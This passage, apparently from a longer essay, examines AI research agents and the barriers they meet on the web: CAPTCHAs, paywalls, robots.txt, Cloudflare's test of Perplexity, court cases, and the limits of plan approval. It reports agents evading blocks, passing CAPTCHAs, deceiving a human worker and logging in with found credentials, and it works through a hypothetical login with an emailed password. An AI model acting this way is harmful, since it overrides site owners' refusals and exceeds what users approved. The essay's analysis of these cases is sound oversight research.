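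But the use of a resource can make a system stop only if it enters the calculation. The developer may count tokens and minutes during training. No score included the nights that Services Australia's analysts spent investigating, or OpenAI's review, which The News International reports was costing more than 500,000 US dollars a day. A token penalty can also push a model toward misconduct that uses fewer tokens, since making up an earnings figure takes far fewer steps than finding one.

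Most runs seem to stay within bounds. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so even thousands of serious incidents would be a tiny fraction. The worst cases also involved internal agents, which aren't a fair sample of what people use. According to the technical report, the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

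A low overall rate is good news for website owners, but it says little about how models behave at a barrier, because most runs never reach one that matters. If the spending figure is on a public page, a model that would break in and a model that would stop behave identically. Write $b$ for the share of runs in which a barrier blocks the only good source, and $q$ for the share of those in which the model gets past it without permission. The overall rate of such crossings is

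$$r = bq$$

If $b$ is one in 10,000 and $q$ is one half, then $r$ is one in 20,000. Nearly every run would be harmless, even though the model ignored half of the barriers it encountered. OpenAI's statement that most of the activity was routine is therefore compatible with a high or low $q$. Estimating $q$ would require counting only the runs in which the model couldn't find the answer anywhere it was allowed to look.

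## CAPTCHAs, paywalls and crawler rules

Before we can count the runs in which a model gets past a barrier, we have to define what getting past one means. The Australian portal blocked some of the agent's requests outright, but other barriers are less strict. Sometimes a model can get in by giving the site's owner what they want, such as a paid subscription. Crawler rules, another common barrier, have no effect unless the visitor's developer chooses to obey them.

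### What each barrier communicates

A CAPTCHA is a short test, such as picking out distorted letters or ticking a box, that is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Site owners use it to distinguish people from automated systems. Google, for example, uses CAPTCHAs in SearchGuard, its protection for search results, as the law blog internetcases explains. A paywall requires payment, and a login requires proof that the visitor is authorized to enter.

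A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) may fetch which pages. *RFC 9309*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the file's format. Under this standard, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The server sends the page to anyone who requests it, without checking whether they have read the file.

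Owners can also set their servers to refuse a particular visitor by name, which makes five barriers that a research run might meet.

| Barrier | What the owner asks for | What happens if the visitor ignores it | When a run can continue without overriding a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A human visitor | The page doesn't open | When the user takes over and does the test |
| Paywall | Payment | The text stays hidden | When the user has paid and the subscription allows software to read |
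| Login | Proof of authority | The page doesn't open | When both the account holder and the site allow it |
| Block on a named visitor | That this visitor stay away | The server refuses the request | When the owner lifts the block |
| robots.txt | That some automated visitors skip some pages | The page opens normally | When the owner didn't mean the rule for this kind of visitor |

A model can't honestly pass a CAPTCHA, because site owners use CAPTCHAs to check that a visitor is human. It can honestly get through a paywall if the ferry official subscribes to the local newspaper and lets the model use her subscription. Logins are more complicated, because the official can lend the model her password but the site may have agreed to admit only her. If a model finds a stranger's login details in public, as OpenAI's agent did in the Census Bureau case, it can log in without anyone's permission.

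A robots.txt file can express a site owner's refusal even though it doesn't block access. If the owner of a small archive disallows all automated visitors because they slow the site down, a model that fetches its pages anyway is doing what the owner asked it not to do. Other rules in these files are only meant to keep search engines from listing duplicate pages, and the owner may not mind if a research system reads those pages. The model usually can't tell which kind of rule it has found.

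### Two models and a "not a robot" check

In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 misled a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA for it. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent passed a "not a robot" check itself while working on a user's task.

The first case involved deceiving a person, which most people would find more troubling. In the second, the site's owner presumably wanted to know what was operating the browser. A defender could argue that a human was behind the visit because the agent was working for one, but nearly every program on the web serves some human's interest, including most of the programs CAPTCHAs are meant to stop.

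The second case also makes passing a CAPTCHA weaker evidence that a visitor is human, because software can pass it too. The owner's refusal of automated visitors is as clear as before, but it depends more on those visitors' willingness to respect it.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

The best-known accusation about crawler rules came from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Some of its customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set their firewalls to block its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still access their content.

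Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025) describes a test of whether Perplexity respected such directives. The company bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have found in the ordinary way. It disallowed all automated visitors in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked the declared crawler, Perplexity disguised further requests as those of an ordinary browser.

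Because the pages were new and hidden, Perplexity could hardly have learned about them from its training data or another website. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's crawler for user requests, ChatGPT-User, fetched the robots.txt file and stopped when it found that the site disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed that rule and showed ChatGPT a block page instead, and it stopped again. Cloudflare saw no follow-up attempts from other crawlers in either case. The two companies therefore handled user-triggered fetches differently in August 2025, and a popular product could evidently be built to respect a site's restrictions.

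Perplexity replied that user-driven agents act only when users make specific requests and fetch only what those requests need, according to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, thevergetoday.pages.dev's copy of an article from The Verge. The company also said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a cloud browser for AI agents that Perplexity uses only "occasionally", and had attributed 3 to 6 million unrelated daily requests to it.

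This reply could undermine Cloudflare's estimate of the volume of disguised traffic. It is a weaker objection to the test itself, because something fetched the hidden pages and Perplexity then described them. Even if the request came from one of the occasional uses of BrowserBase, it still served Perplexity's answer.

Cloudflare had an interest in the result because it sells protection against bots and, the month before, had started letting websites ask AI companies for payment. Others could check the accusation with a similar test, but Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour would almost certainly change once the post was public, so a later test that found nothing wouldn't show that Cloudflare had been wrong.

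When Cloudflare blocked the disguised requests, Perplexity drew on other websites, and its answers were less specific. That loss of detail shows the value of information in a real product.

### What the traffic counts can't show

Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day from Perplexity, and another 3 to 6 million that it considered disguised. If Cloudflare identified them all correctly, disguised requests made up between 11% and 23% of the total. This share doesn't measure how often Perplexity broke the rules, because most of the declared requests may have gone to sites that allowed them.

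For a rate of compliance with robots.txt, we would need to count only the occasions on which the file disallowed a page that the system wanted:

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{disallowed pages it left alone}}{\text{disallowed pages it left alone} + \text{disallowed pages it fetched}}$$

Outsiders can't easily count the pages an AI system skipped to comply with a site's rules. A compliant visitor may read robots.txt and then make no further request, so the site's owner can't tell what it was looking for. Owners can see violations more easily, unless the visitor disguises them. The system's developer could count both from its own records, but it has an interest in reporting high compliance, while a company that sells bot protection has an interest in reporting low compliance. A test like Cloudflare's avoids the counting problem by deliberately creating a situation where the system will either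 follow the rules or break them, though a handful of test sites can't establish how often systems comply.

### Whose visit it is

Perplexity's reply raises the question of whether a model opening a page to answer somebody's question counts as the user's own visit or a crawler's. That question would matter even if Cloudflare had been wrong about everything else.

One argument for calling it the user's visit is that a browser is also a program that requests pages, and nobody expects it to consult robots.txt before showing someone a page. If the ferry official may open the county budget herself, it seems odd that she may not have software open it and tell her the total. *RFC 9309* gives this view some support, since its example of a crawler is a search engine that follows link after link to build an index, and a fetch made for one question isn't much like that.

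But the same standard calls crawlers simply "automated clients", and a research system is automated. The site owner's reasons for the rule may also apply no matter who asked the question. Fifty requests use the same amount of server capacity whether they build an index or answer a ferry official's question, and a publisher that relies on advertising earns nothing from a page that only a model reads.

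Whether a fetch counts as the user's own depends largely on who chose the page. If the official pastes in the address of the budget and asks for a summary, the fetch seems to be hers. If she asks whether the ferry has become more expensive, the model chooses to visit the state auditor's website, which she may not know exists. The model then also determines what counts as "only the content needed." If a company schedules a Deep Research Max job to run every night, the model picks its sources while no one is watching.

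Cloudflare's questions named the test sites, so they were more like a pasted address than an open research question. Perplexity's defence, that such visits are the user's own, is strongest for questions like these, and it might excuse ignoring a general robots.txt rule about crawlers. But an owner whose firewall blocks Perplexity-User has specifically refused the visits that Perplexity makes for its users, and the defence doesn't justify disguising those visits to get past the block.

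### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court to consider the question sided with Perplexity, on fairly narrow grounds, in a case about a shopping assistant. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional Assistant that can find and buy products in a user's Amazon account. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

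On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the judge found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access, whether or not Amazon's customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

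The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company.
2. The Assistant is neither, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
3. The user's browser sent every request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers only received screenshots from the browser and returned instructions on where to go next.
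4. So the user accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity didn't.

The judges added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser. They also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Karnofsky uses "tool" differently, to mean a system that displays its options and leaves people to carry them out. An assistant that fills a shopping basket carries them out itself. The court's definition would also cover an agent that emailed every economist in the country, because that agent still wouldn't be a person. The decision is therefore not evidence that such systems are tools in the sense that matters for AI safety.

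It may not protect deep research products either. The third step depends on requests coming from the user's own browser, but a run that continues while the user is away normally sends them from computers the developer owns or rents. Ropes & Gray warn that a court may reach a different result when a system contacts a site's servers directly. If so, the law could treat two products differently even though both open the same page to answer the same question.

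In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, and that users who had Muse shop for them saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions the users had agreed to. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit against Perplexity but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

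The move to contract law has a precedent in LinkedIn's dispute with the company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ didn't break the anti-hacking law by collecting public data from LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A research system that opens only public pages therefore has a fairly good defence against a hacking charge, but its developer could still lose a contract case.

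### Whether a crawler rule controls access

Site owners can also sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI's crawler GPTBot had bypassed them.

Judge Sidney Stein rejected this on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, in a ruling discussed in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Ziff Davis had also asked to add allegations that all reputable operators obey the files by default, and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to ignore them after employees found that obeying interfered with their work. Stein refused three days after the first ruling, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright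 Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, the file would have no effect on a crawler until the crawler's creator chose to make it obey.

The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI had done what Ziff Davis alleged, or whether ignoring robots.txt was acceptable. The decision concerns one section of one law. Site owners may still try a claim for breach of contract, which *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, identifies as the other main theory. The comparison to a sign on the grass is also more favorable to site owners than it may sound, because someone who walks past the sign knows what the gardener wanted.

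A claim over bypassed CAPTCHAs did better in court. Reddit sued Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells access to search results, over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's service to get past Google's SearchGuard and put the posts into its answers. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the defendants argued SearchGuard can't control access to posts that any human visitor can read. The judge disagreed, comparing it to a house door that recognizes residents' faces and opens only for them, and most of Reddit's copyright claims can go ahead. Koenig's *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a judge also refused to dismiss most of the claims against a third company, Oxylabs.

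It also matters whether the material behind the barrier is copyrighted. Google brought its own case against SerpApi over SearchGuard in California and lost the first ruling. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that the judge permanently dismissed the claims over search results that contained no copyrighted material. The DMCA protects copyrighted works, so it may offer little help to the owner of a site that contains only passenger figures.

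All these rulings came early in their cases, and any of the results could still change. The Reddit judge had to assume that Reddit's allegations were true, and the Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the anti-hacking claim.

### What the lawsuits assume about a fetch

Perplexity is a defendant in both the Amazon and the Reddit cases, which involve different laws and different routes for the requests. So far, the court in the Amazon case has treated the user as the one doing the fetching, while the judge in the Reddit case found it plausible that Perplexity had bypassed the barrier directly, partly because it "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself".

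Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, isn't surprised by the confusion. He compares it with an older case about a remote video recording service, in which the court decided that the customers made the copies, since they pressed the button. He expects courts to look closely at how much the provider of an AI agent does, and to treat the provider as the one acting once its involvement passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

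Amazon says that Perplexity accessed its computers, and Perplexity says that its users did. For understanding research runs, their agreement that someone did may be more useful than their dispute over who. Both positions treat a fetch as an act. When a model answers from memory, there is no such act to attribute to anyone, because no request leaves the developer's machines. This difference counts against the argument that a research run outputs only a report. It doesn't make every fetch a serious act, since a person who opens a web page also accesses somebody's computer, and usually nobody minds.

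Treating the visit as the user's own also has a drawback for users. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Someone who sends an assistant to Amazon knows where it is going, but the ferry official doesn't know which fifty sites the model will open, so she can't have read their terms. If all fifty visits count as hers, she is responsible for choices she neither made nor saw. Goldman has a similar worry about ordinary browsing, where people could run into legal trouble unless they researched their permission to visit each site. But he also acknowledges the opposing point that Amazon had made its wishes about AI agents very clear.

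### Signed identities and payment

Much of the conflict arises because site owners can't tell who is visiting. Visitors normally identify themselves with a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed open standard, a bot's operator cryptographically signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature against a public key. Another company can't produce a valid signature without stealing the private key. Cloudflare noted in August 2025 that ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests.

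A signature proves who sent a request, so a site owner could use signatures to admit one company's research system and refuse another's, or to allow fetches for users but not for training. But an operator that doesn't want to identify itself can leave the signature off. Signing makes commercial sense only if sites treat unsigned automated visitors worse than signed ones. At present, operators can have an incentive not to identify themselves. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but doing so would have made it easier to block.

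Some people, including the writer Mike Masnick, fear that such systems will hand control of the web to a few gatekeepers. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* replies to Masnick that open protocols often include ways to limit access and that robots.txt is itself an open standard for communicating access rules. This is a fair answer about standards, but it is less reassuring about the companies that apply them. When Cloudflare stopped listing Perplexity as a verified bot, its decision affected how a great many websites treated Perplexity's bots.

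Site owners could charge for access instead of refusing it. In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced an option to charge AI companies per crawl and began blocking AI crawlers by default. A system deciding whether to consult a paid source would add the price to the cost of looking. Suppose a paid archive held the same figures as the county's internal accounts, and a right answer about the ferry was worth two dollars to the official. If the newspaper agreed with the model's first guess, the archive would add 0.05 to the expected score, worth 10 cents. If the newspaper contradicted the guess, the archive would add 0.21, worth 42 cents. At a price of 25 cents, a sensible system would buy access only after a contradiction.

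That is also when breaking in is most tempting, so a lawful way to buy the figures would help most. But the developer has to count the price in the score and also penalize getting the figures without paying, or breaking in will still score better than paying. Some owners don't want to sell. Reddit told the court that people discuss their mental health and fertility on its site partly because they can delete what they wrote, and a fee per crawl wouldn't restore that ability.

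## Clarifying questions, plan approval and background runs

The ferry official can influence how a model responds to a login or a crawler rule only if the research product lets her. Most products now let her answer questions before a run, edit a plan, or stop the search partway. If she approves a plan before anything happens, a person decides whether it is carried out, which was the main feature of Karnofsky's tool. How much difference her approval makes depends on what she has approved.

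### The controls in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched deep research in 2025, users could influence a run mostly before it started. Hipolito (2025), in *OpenAI reveals how deep research transforms inquiry*, quotes Isa Fulford as saying that the product asked clarifying questions before it began. A sidebar then showed a summary of its steps and sources. According to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls*, users often complained that they couldn't change their request during the run.

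OpenAI added more controls in February 2026. Its release notes, which MacRumors (2026) quotes, announced that users could edit a research plan beforehand and adjust the direction during the run. OpenAI's help page now describes roughly this sequence:

1. The user describes the result they want and can choose websites or upload files.
2. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions.
3. ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can review and change.
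4. During the run, the user can follow the progress, interrupt, and change the focus or the sources.
5. The user gets a report with links and a history of how the research went.

TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes the plan as a summary of ChatGPT's proposed research and says the user can also cancel at that point. OpenAI's page says the user can review the plan, but does not say that the run waits for that review.

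The choice of sources has changed since then. In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI told users to choose which connected apps a run could use and described the product as "keeping you in control." The current version omits that phrase, and eligible connected apps are now available automatically if their permissions and the workspace settings allow it. The omission may mean nothing, but the new default matters more because a user who connected her document store months ago may forget it is connected when she asks an unrelated question about a ferry.

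According to OpenAI's guide for developers, an intermediate model in ChatGPT asks the clarifying questions and then, less visibly, rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt for the research model. The research model therefore works from instructions that the user didn't write. OpenAI provides sample instructions for developers who want to copy this step, under which the rewriting model shouldn't invent details the user hasn't given and should tell the research model to treat them as flexible. That is sensible when someone who wants a surfboard hasn't mentioned a colour, but it would be a bad rule if the model also treated a user's silence about logins as flexibility.

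### Gemini, Claude and Perplexity

Google's Gemini app has a clearer approval step. *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, as it stood in January 2026, explains that Gemini writes a plan, which the user can change by clicking "Edit plan", and begins the research when the user clicks "Start research". Google Search is the default source. Users can switch it off or add others, such as Gmail and Drive, so a run reads their email only if they select Gmail.

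Claude's users seem to have fewer controls. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes how they switch on Research and ask a question. Claude then searches the web and any connected Google services, and decides what to investigate next. The page doesn't mention a plan for the user to approve, though help pages can omit existing features.

Perplexity released an advanced version of Deep Research in February 2026 (The Tech Outlook, *Perplexity releases an Advanced Deep Research version*, 2026). According to a copy of its help page, Perplexity asks clarifying questions before it starts on a broad query.

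### Runs that a program starts

Companies can also start research runs from their own software, but they lose most of the controls unless their developers rebuild them. OpenAI's research models don't ask for missing information when a program calls them. According to OpenAI's guide, the model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives." OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* adds that the model plans its own sub-questions. Developers can set a maximum number of tool calls, which the guide recommends as the main way to limit cost and waiting time, but this doesn't prevent mistaken calls.

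The developer receives the answer with a list of the tool calls the model made to produce it, including web searches, page visits and code. This list is the most complete account of a run's actions in any of these products, but it arrives after the model has taken them.

In Google's version for developers, a run starts immediately by default. A setting called collaborative planning makes the system return a plan first. The developer's program can send back changes any number of times, and it approves the plan by sending a message with the setting switched off or left out.

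Google's sample code for this last step contains the message "Plan looks good!" If a developer joined the sample steps into one script, it would approve every plan regardless of its content. The samples only demonstrate the commands, and a real product would presumably wait for somebody to click. But Google's servers would receive the same message either way, so an approval in their records doesn't show that a person read the plan.

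### What each control settles

The controls settle different things, as the ferry question shows:

| Control | What the user decides | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | The goal | Count money spent, not money budgeted | How the model will find the figure |
| Plan | The intended steps | Find the official figures for both years | Which pages or accounts the model will open |
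| Choice of sources | Where the model may look | Only county and state websites | What the model does on those sites |
| Live progress and interruption | Whether the run continues | Stop, because the model is reading about the wrong ferry | What it would have done next |

Clarifying questions can be useful, but a question asked before the run can cover only the uncertainties visible in the request. In the worked example, the answer changed when the model used actual spending for both sides of the comparison instead of using the 2024 budget for one. The official could have settled this in a few words if the product had asked at the start, but the model noticed the problem only after seven tool calls.

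Interruption has the opposite weakness. The user can see what the system is doing before deciding to stop it, but has to be watching, and the standard Google system makes a search about every 15 seconds. Stopping a run also prevents only the requests that the software hasn't sent yet. If the model has just searched for a patient's name, the official can stop it from searching for a second patient but can't undo the first search.

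None of these controls gives the user a list of the actions the model will take. A developer couldn't easily add one, because the model chooses most of its actions during the run.

### Whether approval makes the system a tool

A research product that shows its plan and waits for the user's approval seems to do what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, which is to display the best action and let a person decide. This is a better argument for calling the product a tool than the fact that it delivers only text, because the person decides before the product makes its fifty requests rather than after.

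The user sees less than Karnofsky's user would, however. His tool displays the action $A^*$ itself. A research plan displays a description $d$, and the model later picks each action from everything that fits it:

$$a_t \in \{a : a \text{ fits } d\}$$

The user approves a research plan that could be carried out in several ways, and the model chooses among them. In Karnofsky's Google Maps example, the person who accepts a route also drives it, so she is there when the road turns out to be closed. Software carries out a research plan, so the user may not be there when a problem comes up.

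The plan can also change after she has approved it. In its launch post, OpenAI describes deep research as "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters", and Google advertises on its product page that Deep Research thinks before making its next move. Both companies present this as a strength. In the ferry run, the model got the 2014 figures only because it departed from the approved steps, giving up on the county archive and looking for a state review.

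A plan that included every such turn in advance would quickly become too long for anyone to review. If each of eight tool calls can come out in just two ways, there are already $2^8 = 256$ possible paths, and for fifty calls there are more than a quadrillion.

The product could instead ask for approval again whenever the plan changes. OpenAI Academy, the company's training site, advises users to watch "the running plan" and interrupt if necessary, so they may be able to see some of the changes. OpenAI's help page mentions reviewing the plan only before the research begins. Later changes seem to take effect unless the user objects, which is weaker than approval.

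### An approved line that covers a login

Suppose the official asks her question and gets this plan:

1. Find the official figures for the ferry's subsidy and passengers in 2014 and 2024.
2. Find a price index for the same period.
3. Compare the cost per passenger and explain the result.

She reads it and starts the run. It is a good plan, and she would have been wrong to reject it.

In one case, the model downloads the 2024 accounts from the county's website and finds the 2014 figures in the state review. In another, the state never reviewed the ferries, but the county's archive offers older accounts to staff who log in. The official once emailed herself the password, and this product can read her inbox and fill in forms, so the model finds the password, logs in and downloads the accounts.

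Both versions carry out the first line of the plan, but the official was picturing a download when she approved it and hadn't considered a login. If the product had asked her at that moment, she might have agreed, or she might have remembered that the county forbids staff to share passwords with outside software. Her approval also can't replace the county's if the county has refused automated visitors.

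She doesn't seem to have approved the login, because people don't normally take an instruction to cover everything its words allow. An assistant who broke into an office to "find the official figures" couldn't defend himself by pointing to the wording. But then the model has to work out where her approval ends, which the plan was supposed to let her decide. Whether or not her approval covered the login, she didn't make a decision about it.

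The Medicare case had the same structure, although that agent was internal and no user was approving its plans. A plan line such as "find the official spending figures" would have described its task accurately, and a careful reviewer would have had no reason to object.

### The comparison with human employees

It may seem unfair to expect a more detailed plan. A manager who asks an assistant for the official figures doesn't want a list of every website the assistant will visit. She approves the general approach and expects him to change it if the archive is missing some years. Offices have long worked this way, and if this level of detail is enough for people, it could be enough for software.

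The comparison is a reasonable defence of plan approval as a form of supervision. But an assistant whose manager approves his plans is still an agent rather than a tool, and she relies on his judgment for everything the instruction left out. If research systems are like him, they are supervised agents too.

Whether that kind of supervision is enough depends on how good the judgment is. The assistant can phone his manager when he reaches a staff login, and he would be held responsible if he used someone else's password. He also visits perhaps ten pages in the time a model visits eighty, so his manager has more chances to notice something odd. A language model has the advantage of being trained on far more text about privacy rules and website terms than most new employees have read. But if its training scored only the final answers, it may not apply that knowledge when a barrier stands between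 it and the answer.

Employers give new staff less freedom at first and more as they see the results. Karnofsky's proposal to relax human review gradually follows the same logic. For this to work with research products, someone has to check what the model did as well as its reports. The activity history in ChatGPT and the list of tool calls for developers make this at least partly possible.

### Whether people review plans well

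So far the official has been a careful reader, and her plan had no mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do when some plans are flawed. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the results of 248. Each participant used a GPT-3.5 assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

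In a study by He and colleagues, an assistant first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided participants into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check each action before the assistant carried it out. Three of the six initial plans were correct and three had flaws. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to the right outcome.

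Participants' trust in a plan had almost nothing to do with its quality. Across all groups, the correlation between the two was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among participants who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. One participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

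Letting people edit plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality because participants damaged good plans more than they repaired bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, the plan for setting an alarm fell from a perfect 5 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. Participants did make an effort, since 104 of the 121 who could edit changed at least one plan.

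Editing did help with one flawed plan. The task required two currency trades, but the assistant had put both in a single step and could take only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing, compared with 10% to 13% with it. Most people didn't fix the problem even though the tutorial had explained the rule about steps.

Even when the final plan got the top score, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases, usually because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. He and colleagues point out that users couldn't tell how a step in the plan would become an action, which is also the problem with "find the official figures".

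Checking each action worked somewhat better. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When it acted alone, 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result. When they could check its actions, 22% to 23% did. He and colleagues conclude that involving users during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but both made the work more demanding.

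These tasks needed only a few actions each. If the official took ten seconds to check each of eighty searches, she would spend more than 13 minutes checking, which is most of the time a standard Google run takes and long enough to do some of the research herself.

The study has limits as evidence about research products. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and newer models probably write better plans. Participants couldn't revise the plan once the actions had started, whereas ChatGPT's users can interrupt a run and change its focus or sources. The participants were also paid to work on other people's errands. The official knows her county and cares about the answer, so she may notice more. However, a reader could find the mistakes in the study's plans by reading them, while the text of the official's plan doesn't mention the login.

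There is some evidence that people take more care over research requests. Hipolito reports that, in 2025, Fulford said users put a lot of effort into refining their prompts, often with another model's help. She thought this made sense given the long wait. Her account suggests that users think hard about the goal, but it doesn't show how closely they read a plan the product wrote.

Vendors could find out from their own records whether users read a plan before approving it. They know how many seconds pass between showing the plan and the click that starts the run, how often users edit the plan, and how often they interrupt the run. A direct test would be to insert a line that almost nobody would want, such as "contact the ferry's crew for comment", and count how many users remove it. The product would have to drop the line before the run began.

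### When nobody is watching

Users can interrupt a run only if they are present, but the companies encourage them to leave, as OpenAI did in its launch post. Google says that a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes, that users can leave the chat in the meantime, and that the notification may appear on a locked phone. Being able to leave is most of the product's appeal, since few people would pay for a research assistant they had to watch.

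The user is normally absent during a background run. OpenAI recommends this mode for research that a program starts, and Google requires it. According to The Decoder, Google sees background work such as its overnight due diligence report as the ideal use of Deep Research Max. Someone may have approved a plan for that report the day before, but the analysts who want it will be asleep when the model reaches a registration form or finds a confidential document that someone put online by mistake.

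Such moments needn't be common to matter. If each page visit has a probability $p$ of raising a choice the user would have wanted to make, the probability that a run with $n$ visits raises at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 200 and the visits are independent. The chance of at least one such choice is then 33% in a run with 80 visits and 55% in a run with 160. A nightly job would include one several times a month even if the true $p$ were half as large.

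The developer has to decide in advance what happens when a background run needs to ask a question. Google's basic sample program doesn't handle this case. It only checks every ten seconds whether the run has completed or failed. The system could pause until somebody answers, but a run that pauses at two in the morning won't have a report ready by eight, which is what the customer paid for. The system could also make the choice itself. That keeps the report on time, but the approval from the day before then covers whatever the model decides.

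A third option is to skip the source and note in the report that older accounts exist behind a staff login. No one needs to be awake during the run, and the official can decide in the morning whether to ask the archive for the accounts. The report is less complete, but this approach is very close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool that reports what further data would help.

Repeated jobs add another problem because an approval can become outdated. Suppose the official sets up a weekly report on the ferry in January and approves its plan. In March the county moves its accounts behind a login. The plan's wording is the same, but the step "find the official figures" now requires logging in, which she was never asked about.

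## Research systems designed to act less

Developers can settle many questions about approval in advance by leaving actions out of a research system. If the system cannot log in, for example, nobody has to work out whether the ferry official's approval in January covers a login in March. Five designs leave out actions to different degrees.

| Design | What it removes | What the model can still do |
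|---|---|---|
| Web switched off | Every search and page visit | Answer from memory and from documents the user supplies |
| Fixed pipeline | The choice of what to look up and when to stop | Write an answer from whatever the software finds |
| Frozen corpus or cached pages | Requests to other people's websites during the run | Search stored copies as often as it likes |
| Permitted sites | Visits to every site not on the list | Use the listed sites in any way the software allows |
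| Proposed searches | Automatic execution of what the model writes | Choose which searches to propose |

### Searching a frozen corpus

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a stored collection of documents for questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. o3 failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions, and they dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages it cited. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for better pages where it fell short. The final set has 830 questions.

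A collection of only those pages would have been too easy to search, so the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and added the pages Google returned for them. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 that are distractions.

The models searched it with a retriever, a program that ranks documents by how well they fit a query. BM25, an older retriever, matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to compare meanings. Each search returned the openings of five documents.

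| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
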